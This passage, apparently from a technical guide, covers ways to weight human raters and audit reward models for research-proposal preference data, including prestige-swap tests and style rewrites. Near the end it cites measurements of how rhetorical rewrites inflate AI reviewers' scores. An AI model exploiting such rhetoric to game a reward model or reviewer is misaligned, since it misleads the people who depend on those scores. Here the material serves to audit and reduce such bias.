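When trust in a rater is positive, the model learns from the rater's choices. When trust is near zero, it ignores them, and when trust is negative, it learns the opposite of them. Negative trust makes sense for a rater who reliably picks the wrong answer, because those choices are as informative as the choices of a rater who reliably picks the right one.

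Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the formula's probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone can't determine which version is correct. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by starting with equal trust and scores of zero, so that the first training step follows the majority. In simulations, the method found the correct scores in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who reversed the truth, but never with one reliable rater and three reversers. The researchers describe the method as a majority rule, not a guarantee of correctness.

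Negative trust is dangerous in research preference data. If the prestigious item in the example were worse on 60 pairs instead of 40, the two accurate raters would match the majority only 40% of the time, and the method could assign them negative trust. The reward model would then learn to avoid what the two best raters preferred. A developer who uses this method should at least set a floor of zero on trust.

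*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and then gives more weight to comparisons on which the reliable raters agree. Like TASTE's confidence filter, this would put unusual proposals at a disadvantage, because good raters tend to disagree about them.

### Agreement with oneself

A developer can instead ask whether a rater gives the same answer twice. A rater who reverses many choices on a second reading can't be very accurate, whatever other people think. If a rater repeats a share c of his or her choices, and the two readings are independent, accuracy can be at most

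(1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

A rater who makes the same choice on two thirds of repeated questions is right at most 79% of the time. This limit is too high for raters who remember their first answers, because they will look more consistent than they are.

People often score the same item differently when they rate it again. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of chatbot conversations on a 100-point scale. The typical rater scored near-identical items at least 15 points apart in 56% of pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Close calls seem especially unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days, and those they had marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left such choices out of their tests. Raters should therefore all repeat the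 same pairs, because otherwise those who get easy pairs will look the most reliable.

In the five-rater example, all five would presumably give the same answers each time, so weighting them by self-consistency would give them equal weights. This is better than weighting by agreement, which reverses the weights, but it doesn't identify the accurate pair. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect people who apply an odd interpretation of the question every time.

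Weighting raters by consistency can also change the verdict. In a second dataset, about harmful prompts, the more consistent raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. When judging research, a rater with a settled, conventional view may easily repeat an answer, while someone who takes a strange proposal seriously may waver. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

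### Scoring raters by outcomes

Outcome-based weighting gives more influence to raters whose past forecasts proved right. Only a track record based on outcomes can show that a majority is wrong.

To score forecasts, the developer asks each rater for the probability that A will outperform B. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if A wins and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A rater who says 80% scores 0.04 if A wins and 0.64 if it loses, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Overconfidence worsens the score. A rater who says 95% every time and is right 70% of the time averages 0.27, which is worse than always saying 50%.

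Individual scores don't measure how much a rater adds to the group, because a rater who is right only when everyone else is right contributes nothing new. Budescu and Chen (2015) proposed contribution weighting, which compares the group's score with and without each rater. Raters who improve the group's score get weight in proportion to the improvement, and the rest get none.

In the five-rater example, the group's forecast is the share of raters who choose the better item. That share is 100% on 60 pairs and 40% on the other 40, for an average Brier score of 0.144. Removing one of the three raters drawn to prestige improves the score to 0.100, while removing one of the other two worsens it to 0.225. Contribution weighting therefore drops the three and keeps the two, who choose the better item in the 40 disputed pairs.

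Budescu and Chen tested the method on forecasts of current events and of economic indicators. It beat both equal weights and weights based on each forecaster's individual score.

### Cooke's classical model

The longest record of outcome-based weighting comes from engineering and public health, where Roger Cooke developed what he calls the classical model. It works like this:

1. Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. They give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity.
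2. The analyst computes each expert's statistical accuracy, which is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the expert's if the percentiles were right. If seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that probability is about nine in a million.
3. The analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the range.
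4. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst sets the cutoff where the combined forecast scores best.
5. The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

A fair test has to set the weights on some calibration questions and score the result on others. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), and performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the count to 42 of 49 in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020). Performance weights lost some statistical accuracy (0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights), but their ranges were narrow enough to outweigh the loss.

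Cooke co-wrote both papers, and other researchers have found weaker evidence for performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen found performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests left out one question at a time, a method they consider biased against performance weights.

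Much of the benefit may come from asking experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues found that equally weighted combinations of experts' full distributions gave predictions 46% closer to the truth, by their measure, than a simple average of the experts' middle estimates. Performance-weighted predictions were 65% closer, so weighting by performance improved on equal weighting by about 13%.

Fine-tuning the weights can also backfire. In the simulations of *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), weights with an optimized cutoff fell almost entirely on one or two experts and did little or no better than equal weights on new questions, while performance weights without the cutoff clearly beat equal weights. In real studies, however, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did best when they put everything on the single best expert. But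 for a dataset meant to capture a field's taste, one expert's judgment is a narrow base, even if that person forecasts well.

### How many outcomes a developer needs

Cooke's studies separate good experts from bad ones with only 7 to 17 calibration questions. They can do so because a missed range says a lot about an expert who claimed to be 90% sure. A choice between two proposals says much less. To tell a rater who is right 60% of the time from a coin toss, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer needs

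n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

resolved comparisons. A 55% rater would need about 780. Telling a 65% rater from a 60% rater would take about 1,470 comparisons each, if they judged different pairs. Wen and colleagues' specialists spent 9.1 minutes on each choice, so 194 choices would take one rater 29 hours.

Choosing raters by short track records mostly selects for luck. Wen and colleagues also computed a ceiling for human accuracy by choosing the best specialist on each topic after seeing the results, and these specialists were right 60% of the time. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing independently at random would be right about 69% of the time, so the 60% is no evidence that any of the specialists had skill.

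The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the panel's average, which moves the weights toward equality. Suppose raters average 55%, and about two thirds of them have a true accuracy within 5 points of that. The developer can then treat every rater as if he or she had already judged 100 pairs at 55%:

estimated accuracy = (correct + 55) / (resolved + 100)

| Rater's record | Raw accuracy | Raw weight | Shrunk accuracy | Shrunk weight |
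|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9 correct | 78% | 1.25 | 57% | 0.28 |
| 130 of 200 correct | 65% | 0.62 | 62% | 0.48 |
| None yet | – | – | 55% | 0.20 |

Raw weights give the rater with nine results twice the influence of the one with 200. After shrinkage, the longer record counts for more.

Weights can help only if some raters really are better than others, which isn't guaranteed. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had fifteen practitioners predict the results of 50 A/B tests, in which companies show different users different versions of something. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when highly confident. The majority was right on 24 of the 50 tests. The paper attributes this to shared error, though fifteen people tossing coins independently would produce much the same figures. No weighting scheme can make a panel like this accurate. A developer who finds that no rater's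 record differs reliably from the average should keep equal weights.

### Where the outcomes come from

Published experiments are the cheapest source of pairs with a known winner. Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract competing methods and their results from conference papers. They paired methods only within one paper, because experiments in different papers use different settings. The winner was the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. This gave them 6,000 training pairs and 1,585 test pairs that people had checked. A possible weakness is that researchers usually run both sides of the comparison in their own papers, and they have a reason to make their own method look good.

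In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) instead took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. This reduces the influence of any one paper's authors, but a method can lead a leaderboard because its developers tuned it better or trained a larger model.

Either collection could supply 194 test questions for every rater, as long as the rater hasn't read the papers. Both are also large enough to train a model without using raters. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned model chose the winner in 77% of their test pairs. On the 45 pairs that specialists also judged, the model was right on 64.4% and the specialists' majority vote on 48.9%. The small model that Mule and colleagues trained scored 77.1% on their test, and GPT-5 scored 61.1%. A developer with this many outcomes needs human raters mainly for questions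 that the outcomes don't answer, such as whether a result would matter.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use outcomes without scoring raters. The method computes how each training example affects a reward model's error on a small trusted set, then gives more weight to the examples that reduce that error. With about 6,800 trusted comparisons on science, mathematics and coding, it cut the error on new comparisons by 15%. A developer could use resolved research comparisons as the trusted set, though most fields could not assemble one that large.

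Carrying out proposals gives cleaner evidence but takes much more work. The 43 people who executed ideas for *The Ideation-Execution Gap* spent an average of 103 hours each, or about 4,400 hours in all. Reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand, and those scores barely predicted the scores of the finished projects. The correlation for overall quality was 0.16 for the 19 human ideas and −0.09 for the 24 AI-written ones, and both figures are rough because the samples are small. The outcome was also another panel's opinion of a short paper, so any taste the two panels share would look like foresight. The 43 ideas form 903 possible pairs, but those pairs come from only 43 results and provide much less evidence than 194 independent comparisons would.

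Replications have a clear answer that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation, but they are also scarce. The two replication studies described earlier each covered fewer than 30 claims.

Raters' track records can't be based on citations or publication in top journals, because raters who follow prestige would then have the best records. The journal tiers have the same problem.

### The tilt toward quick answers

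Raters can build a track record only on questions that resolve quickly, and those questions aren't a fair sample of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well people and models design experiments on eight AI research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn ran every proposed experiment, so they chose tasks that take little computing power and usually under ten minutes to score. They also supplied the research problem, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well people or models choose a problem worth solving.

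The winning work was conventional. A language model classified the submissions that the human experts had chosen as their final ones, and 92% either followed an existing recipe or combined published components essentially unchanged. The rest changed a component, and none invented one. None of the 540 submissions from AI models contained an invention either. If a developer weights raters by their forecasts of experiments like these, it will favor people who are good at predicting which familiar method will win. That skill is valuable but may not carry over to an idea that needs ten years and a new instrument.

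Outcomes also exist only for ideas that somebody tried. Consensus has already influenced which ideas those are, and failed attempts often go unpublished.

A developer can limit the damage by asking raters separately whether a method will work and whether the answer would be worth having, as with specialists and raters from other fields. Outcome-based weights then apply only to the first question, and every rater counts equally on the second.

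### Crediting a minority without outcomes

For proposals that nobody will test soon, a method from Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) offers a partial substitute. Each rater says which item is better and predicts what share of the other raters will choose each one. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" item, the one that more raters chose than the group predicted.

The method works because well-informed people often know what others will get wrong. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. People who know that it's Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia. Both groups therefore predict a large vote for Philadelphia, and when the actual vote is smaller, Harrisburg is surprisingly popular.

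For the 40 disputed pairs, suppose the three raters who choose the prestigious item expect 90% of people to agree with them. The two dissenters know that prestige sways people and expect 70% to choose it. On average, the raters predict that 82% will choose the prestigious item, but only 60% do. They predict 18% for the other item and 40% choose it, so the method correctly picks that item. The developer can then score raters by how often they choose the surprisingly popular item, which gives the two accurate raters the better record.

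Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, including general knowledge, the prices of artworks and whether skin lesions were malignant. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. The method is harder to apply to research proposals because it relies on a minority that has better information and knows that others lack it. Members of a mistaken fringe also know they are outnumbered. If a tenth of raters believe in a discredited theory and everyone else predicts that only 2% do, the theory will count as surprisingly popular.

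The method also needs several raters for each pair and a second answer from each rater, so it costs too much to use on a whole training set. A developer could try it on pairs the raters disagreed on, after checking that it beats a simple vote on resolved pairs.

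## One pooled score or a separate model for each rater

Weighting raters by track record assumes there is a right answer that some people find more often than others. Critics of pooling reject that assumption for at least part of what raters judge, because two good researchers can want different things from a project. A single score trained on many people's choices will mostly reflect what the majority wants. On this view, pooling causes consensus bias, and the remedy is to model each rater separately.

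### What a rating is

The dispute turns on what a rater is there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. A rater can extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for. She can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or she can have authority, as one of a representative group whose decision the developer has agreed to accept. For research proposals, these roles call for different recruits:

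| What the rating is | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's taste | People who judge as the developer would | Somebody misread the developer's wishes |
| Evidence about which ideas will work | People with relevant knowledge | Mostly noise, which a vote can reduce |
| Evidence about what researchers value | A representative sample of researchers | The spread is part of the answer |
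| Authority over what to pursue | A random, representative group | The developer needs a fair voting rule |

Weighting raters by their track record makes sense when their ratings are evidence about which ideas will work, but it makes little sense when the raters represent a community, because being good at forecasting doesn't give someone a greater claim to speak for the others.

Developers can mix these roles by accident. Coyne gives the example of recruiting people for their varied perspectives and then averaging the differences away. Vague instructions cause a similar problem, since a rater asked only which proposal is better may answer on behalf of herself, her field or the developer.

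Coyne advises splitting a judgment into parts and choosing a role for each. Whether a technique will generalize is a question of fact, so a developer can reasonably pool raters' opinions about it, but no experiment can settle how to weigh novelty against tractability. TASTE's raters often disagreed about both kinds of question.

### How pooling buries a minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry model learns when its raters want different things. Given enough data and randomly chosen pairs, it ranks items by Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer an item to each of the others. Strength of feeling drops out. Suppose seven raters have conventional taste, three do not, and all ten score three proposals from 1 to 9:

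| Proposal | Seven raters | Three raters | Average share of wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 7 | 6 | 85% | 6.7 |
| Weak but familiar | 5 | 4 | 35% | 4.7 |
| Unusual | 4 | 9 | 30% | 5.5 |

The model trained on choices ranks the unusual proposal last, below one that nobody thinks is good. It would rank the unusual proposal second if it were trained on scores instead, because a regression on scores converges to the average. But scores are hard to compare across raters, since a 9 from one may mean no more than a 7 from another.

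Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that Borda count gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants her own school's approach to win can rank its strongest rival below proposals she knows are worse.

### A reward model for each researcher

*TIGER* is the most direct attempt to keep raters apart. Its team took 400 research requests that people had submitted to an idea-generation service and had five language models propose one idea each. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them, without knowing which model had written which. Three language models rated the same ideas. The team trained one reward model per rater on 320 of the requests, then checked how often each reward model put pairs of ideas from the other 80 in the order each researcher had chosen:

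| Whose ratings trained the model | Correct for PhD researcher 1 | Correct for PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher's | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher's | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra's | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash's | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Using one researcher's model to predict the other's preferences lowers accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points in one case and 5.3 in the other. The swapped model keeps 93% and 82%, respectively, of the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. The true gaps may be even smaller, because the team chose each model's stopping point by its accuracy on those same 80 requests, which inflates the measured accuracy of a researcher's own model.

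So these two people share most of the taste that a reward model can learn from their ratings. Some of that shared taste may just be agreement about which models write better ideas. The five models that wrote the ideas ranged from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Sol, so that agreement alone would produce much of this pattern. The two people may also share biases. TIGER has no model trained on both people's ratings together, and a developer would need to see one before giving up pooling.

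The models trained on language models' ratings did far worse, and one did worse than guessing. That is a strong reason not to use a language model's ratings in place of a researcher's. But the comparison is confounded, because the language models scored ideas on a list of qualities such as novelty and feasibility, while the researchers gave a single overall rating.

The evidence that a personal reward model leads to better ideas for that person is weaker. The two researchers each judged 30 pairs of ideas, with one idea in each pair from a generator trained on their own taste and the other from GPT-4.1, a much older model. They preferred their own generator's idea in 19 and 17 pairs. A combined split at least as uneven as 36 to 24 would occur about 15% of the time by chance. Neither researcher compared their own generator with the other's. The language models did, and each chose the generator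 trained on its own ratings between 63% and 97% of the time.

### Adapting a shared model from 15 comparisons

Few researchers will rate 2,000 ideas. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, start from a shared model and adjust it to each person:

1. A language model scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everybody.
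2. A population model learns how much each criterion counts, along with rules for special cases. Its labels come from three language models that see what happened after publication, including citations. The finished model sees only what was available at the proposal stage.
3. A researcher chooses between the proposals in 15 pairs. The system shifts the weights to fit, and adds a personal rule only if the rule corrects at least one wrong prediction on those pairs and spoils none.

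Seven quantum-algorithm researchers each supplied 15 comparisons for adapting the population model and 10 for testing. A prediction counted only if it was right with the proposals in both orders, and pairs on which the researcher felt confident counted for more. The adapted models scored 69.3%, against 64.2% for the best rival personalization method, but the population model scored 68.0% before adaptation. The personal comparisons therefore added 1.3 points, or about one of the 70 test pairs.

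The average may hide real differences between people. Two of the researchers, labelled U04 and U05, judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five. The population model could not match both of them on any of those five, while the adapted models matched both on three. With adaptation, the number of correct predictions rose from four to eight for U04 and fell from seven to six for U05.

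U04 and U05 disagreed on five of the ten pairs, so a single shared ranking could match at most 15 of their 20 choices. The population model matched 11 and the personal models 14, so a better shared model could in principle have matched more than either. Two people choosing at random would also disagree on about five pairs in ten, so both researchers would need to repeat their choices to show how much of their disagreement is taste.

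Personal models also depend on the shared model they start from. Fan and colleagues replaced their population model with three existing AI judges and kept the same 15 comparisons. The scores after adaptation were 58.3%, 64.4% and 66.7%, and the 64.4% came from a small version of Scientific Judge, which learned from citations. Fifteen choices don't erase the starting model's preferences, so if it favours the topics of famous laboratories, each personal model is likely to favour them too.

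### Sharing the scores or sharing the weights

Fan and colleagues share the criterion scores and let the weights vary from person to person. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) treats variation in the weights as a fault. It fits one function, f, that turns criterion scores into an overall rating for the whole community of reviewers. A review with criterion scores x and overall rating y then has a "commensuration bias" of

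|f(x) − y|

The argument is about fairness. Many papers are close to the acceptance threshold, so a small difference in how reviewers weigh the criteria can decide whether a paper is accepted, and the author has no say in who reviews it.

The community's weights may be a poor choice for training a generator. The scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed cared more about probability than novelty, so in a function fitted to all of them, anyone who put novelty first would count as biased. It is safer to pool the scores on each criterion, where one rater's extra knowledge can correct another's error, and to choose the weights openly.

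### What separate models cost

Separate models don't remove a bias that all raters share, such as a preference for famous laboratories, because each rater's model learns it. They also preserve biases that pooling would weaken, such as a rater's preference for ideas like her own. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that extreme personalization can create echo chambers.

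Separate models also need more data from each rater. At three minutes an idea, TIGER's 2,000 ratings would take each researcher 100 hours. If a developer instead splits a fixed number of ratings among ten people's models, each model gets a tenth of the data and its noise is about three times as large. Splitting the ratings is a poor choice if tastes differ as little as they did between TIGER's two researchers.

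With a separate model for each rater, someone must choose whose model steers the generator. TIGER avoids that choice by giving each researcher a separate generator, which suits a personal assistant. Fan and colleagues likewise used their system to rank proposals for 20 individual researchers. In 68% of the untied side-by-side comparisons, the researchers engaged more with its picks than with those of a model prompted with the same history.

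A developer with one generator for a whole field has to combine the models, and averaging their scores pools the raters at a later step. Halpern and colleagues suggest sampling instead. If one model represents 30% of the raters, a generator trained on that model's scores would answer 30% of the requests.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A developer can also preserve disagreement in the labels without modelling each person. Halpern and colleagues train a small set of reward models to split in the same proportions as the raters. If 30% of raters prefer the unusual proposal, models with 30% of the total weight should score it higher too. The first model learns from the share of votes each item received, and each later model learns from the remaining error.

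They tested this on four sets of ratings of chatbot answers and summaries. Two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that must name one winner for each pair. That is an easy benchmark to beat, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives probabilities and can come close to a 70–30 split. But that model would give the same 30% whether ten raters found the choice close or three of them were sure the majority was wrong.

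Developers can't fully determine which of these happened from vote shares alone, because many mixtures of raters produce the same shares. They should therefore record who gave each rating, even if they plan to pool the ratings. They also need several raters per pair.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the population with little loss of accuracy. This is a sensible protection against extreme views in a chatbot, but in a dataset of research taste it could remove the models that identify good unusual ideas.

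Siththaranjan and colleagues have a reward model predict a range of scores for each item instead of one number. They trained it on a mix of helpfulness ratings and harmlessness ratings, and the range widened where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing wide ranges then made the model much less likely to give the higher score to answers that broke its safety rules. A developer looking for unusual ideas could instead give wide ranges a bonus.

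### Reserving room for minority support

How large should such a bonus be? Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, put a version of this question to biomedical scientists who had won NIH grants. The scientists ranked real project abstracts, each shown with 30 invented reviewer scores. On average they would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance, which amounts to the rule

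value = average score + 0.1 × variance

In the earlier example, the unusual proposal's scores have a variance of 5.25, so its value rises from 5.5 to about 6.0. The solid proposal still wins with 6.7. The rule would change few decisions in practice. When Carson and colleagues used the preferences of scientists working close to the topic, it changed about 10% of the decisions near the funding line. Those scientists liked disagreement the most, which is some reassurance about using specialists as raters.

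These are scientists' opinions about how to fund research, and nobody has shown that divisive projects turn out better. The variance in scores also rises when one rater misreads a proposal, so a bonus for variance rewards confusing proposals as well as bold ones.

Some funders protect minority support more directly. Feliciani (2026) describes in *Wildcard in the review panel* a "golden ticket" that lets each reviewer fund one proposal per call, whatever the others think. Two private foundations, Villum Fonden and the Volkswagen Foundation, use such tickets, but so few projects depend on them that measuring their effect will take many years. Similarly, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues found in *Catching outliers* that major venture capital firms let a single enthusiastic partner approve an early-stage investment but require a majority for later ones. The firms say they do this to catch outliers.

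An early-stage rule suits research ideas if a few are worth far more than the rest and trying one takes few resources. A developer could let each rater protect one proposal in every 20 before any discussion, and keep those proposals among the preferred items whatever their average score.

A rule that follows the most enthusiastic rater will pick many proposals by mistake, because ratings are noisy. If ten people rate an ordinary proposal, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations of one rater's noise above the proposal's merit. Feliciani suggests asking reviewers to justify a ticket and explain why they expect the others to object. A developer could also ask the rater to score the proposal again some weeks later, and drop the protection if the enthusiasm has gone.

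### Training by research school

A developer can also train one model per field or research school. This needs less data per person than individual models and keeps a small school from being outvoted. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) supports separating fields at least partly. It concludes that scoring and decision standards in machine learning differ by topic, so recorded scores can't be compared across topics without modeling those differences.

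Grouping raters also has drawbacks. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrow groups may supply too little data, as the chemists did in the survey by Bao and colleagues. A model trained on one school's ratings will also learn that school's prejudices, including its opinion of rival schools if its members rate those schools' work.

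Scores from separate school models also can't be compared across schools, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Having some raters judge pairs that span two schools would put the scores on one scale, but those raters' own loyalties would decide which school comes out ahead. The alternative is to set each school's share of the training picks in advance. Similarly, Congress and the executive branch have a large say in how the NIH divides money among broad research areas before reviewers rank the proposals within each one.

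## Testing a dataset for inherited prestige and consensus

Any bias that all the raters share ends up in the scores, whether a developer pools the raters or models them separately. Much of the disagreement about how to collect preference data is about how large such biases are. A team can measure their size in its own raters and reward model.

### Swapping names for human raters

The most direct test of prestige bias shows the same proposal to different raters under a prominent name and an unknown one, as in the experiment with the Nobel laureate's paper. A team could run it like this:

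1. Pick proposals that earlier raters found middling and that nobody has posted online. Names matter most in close calls, and a rater who can look up the real author will see through the swap.
2. Write several author lines of each kind, so that the result doesn't depend on one name. Howell and colleagues paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. Each pair differed in prestige but shared a region.
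3. Give each rater one version of each proposal, chosen at random, and never both.
4. Once the scores are in, ask raters whether they believed the author line, and tell them about the swap.
5. Subtract the average score under the unknown names from the average under the prominent ones.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations with a two-sided 5% test, each arm needs

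n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175 ratings

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A team that collects choices instead of scores can put the prominent name on one randomly chosen proposal in each pair and count how often that proposal wins. Distinguishing a 57% win rate from 50% takes about 400 choices.

The formula for scores assumes that ratings are independent. If each rater gives m ratings, all under the same kind of name, the number of ratings needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from some raters being more generous than others. With ten ratings per rater and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each arm needs 490 ratings. A better design shows every rater prominent names on half the proposals and unknown names on the other half. Differences in generosity then cancel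 out, and 140 ratings per arm are enough, though a few raters may guess what the test is about.

A dataset can still be biased when the result is near zero. With 175 independent ratings per arm, the 95% interval extends about 0.21 on either side of the estimate, and a reward model trained on thousands of ratings could easily learn a bias of 0.2. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many ratings.

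### Swapping names for a model

The same test is far easier to run on a model, because the model doesn't remember the first version when it scores the second. Most published audits of this kind use language models as reviewers, but their results also indicate which biases a reward model built on a language model may inherit.

Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini ten *PNAS* articles, each under 40 invented names and four universities, and repeated every combination 50 times. Five prompts covered an editor's and a reviewer's judgments, producing 402,500 responses. A low-prestige university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the share of reviewers' verdicts recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant increase. Adding any name lowered rejections by 1.7 percentage points, so a team shouldn't score some proposals with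 an author line and others without one.

These effects are small, and the articles had already passed peer review, so few were near the point of rejection. The 402,500 responses also come from only ten papers. Repeating a prompt 50 times measures the effects precisely for those ten but gives little evidence about other papers. For a reward model, it is better to test several hundred proposals once or twice each.

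*Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) shows that whole-number ratings can hide a model's preference for highly ranked universities. The study attached the names of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities to 252 conference submissions and tested nine models. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B, a small model, gave the same whole-number rating to both kinds of university in 94% of comparisons. When the researchers instead averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, the highly ranked university scored higher in 69% of comparisons and lower in 27%. A reward model outputs a continuous number, so training could use a preference that whole-number ratings hide.

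A win rate measures how consistent a preference is, not how large, since a gap of 0.01 counts as a win. The team should therefore report the gap as a share of the model's own spread between weak and strong proposals. A gap that looks modest can be a large share of that spread. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, papers that people rated 2.7 on average got 4.3 to 5.6 from the models, and those rated 6.4 got 5.7 to 6.5. The models scored good papers perhaps a point higher than poor ones, so the half point that Claude Opus 5 added for a famous author was a large bonus.

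Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of affiliation in two open models that reviewed 165 submissions. One model's scores averaged 7.43 with no authors shown, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones. But when the models read the text alone, both gave every group of papers an average score of 7.0 to 7.2, whether human reviewers had averaged 3.4 or 6.8. Models that barely respond to merit may not respond to anything else, so this result is only weak evidence that they are free of prestige bias.

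A team can guard against this by planting a bias. It adds 0.3 to the training scores of proposals that carry the name of some arbitrary university, trains a second reward model on the altered data, and runs the swap on that model. If the test doesn't detect the planted bonus, it could also have missed a real one.

Even a sensitive name-swap test can miss a model's bias. In the earlier example, a model that never read the names still learned to overrate cluster proposals by 0.18, so changing the author line would not change its scores. To find the bias, the team has to collect fresh blind ratings, put the model's scores on the same scale, and check whether the model overrates cluster proposals compared with the blind raters. Detecting a gap of 0.18 takes about 485 blind ratings of each kind of proposal.

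That assumes the team knows which cue to look for. If it can only compare proposals from famous and unknown laboratories, and half of all proposals need a cluster, the gap shrinks to 0.11 and the test needs about 1,350 ratings per group.

### Changing the prose and keeping the idea

A style test rescores rewrites of the same proposal. Unlike the name swap, a rewrite can change more than the trait being tested. A model told to make a text more confident may also fix its typos, so the change in score mixes the two effects.

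Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, get around this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of confidence on a reward model's score, r, starting from a cautious proposal, the team does the following:

1. Have a model rewrite the proposal in a confident style and change nothing else.
2. Have the same model rewrite the result in a cautious style.
3. Compute r(confident rewrite) − r(cautious rewrite of the rewrite), and average over many proposals.

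The team compares the two rewritten texts with each other, not with the original, so both have had their typos fixed. For a proposal that starts confident, the team reverses the order of the rewrites. The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the reward without interacting with confidence.

The first assumption can fail. In the rewrites by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the confident versions scored 0.97 on an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, and the cautious versions scored 0.90. The hedges themselves caused part of that difference, since removing hedging and emphasis raised the lower score to 0.94.

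Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrote 120 conference submissions in opposite directions on six features and had five models review them. The average change in the overall score, in points, was:

| Feature | Pushed up | Pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertive claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
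| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Contributions set out prominently | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The middle rows show why a team should test both directions. Setting out the contributions prominently raised scores by 0.19, but blending them into the narrative also raised scores, so some of the gain came from the rewriting itself. A team that tested only the prominent version would overstate the effect of prominence.

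The top three features are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues let the rewriter change tables and the presentation of results. A reviewer who reacts to a broader claim may be judging its content. Someone who knows the field should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals before the team treats such an effect as a bias. The study's 4,200 manuscripts and roughly 42,000 reviews cost just under $30,000 in model fees. A test of the same size on proposals would probably cost less, since they are much shorter than papers.

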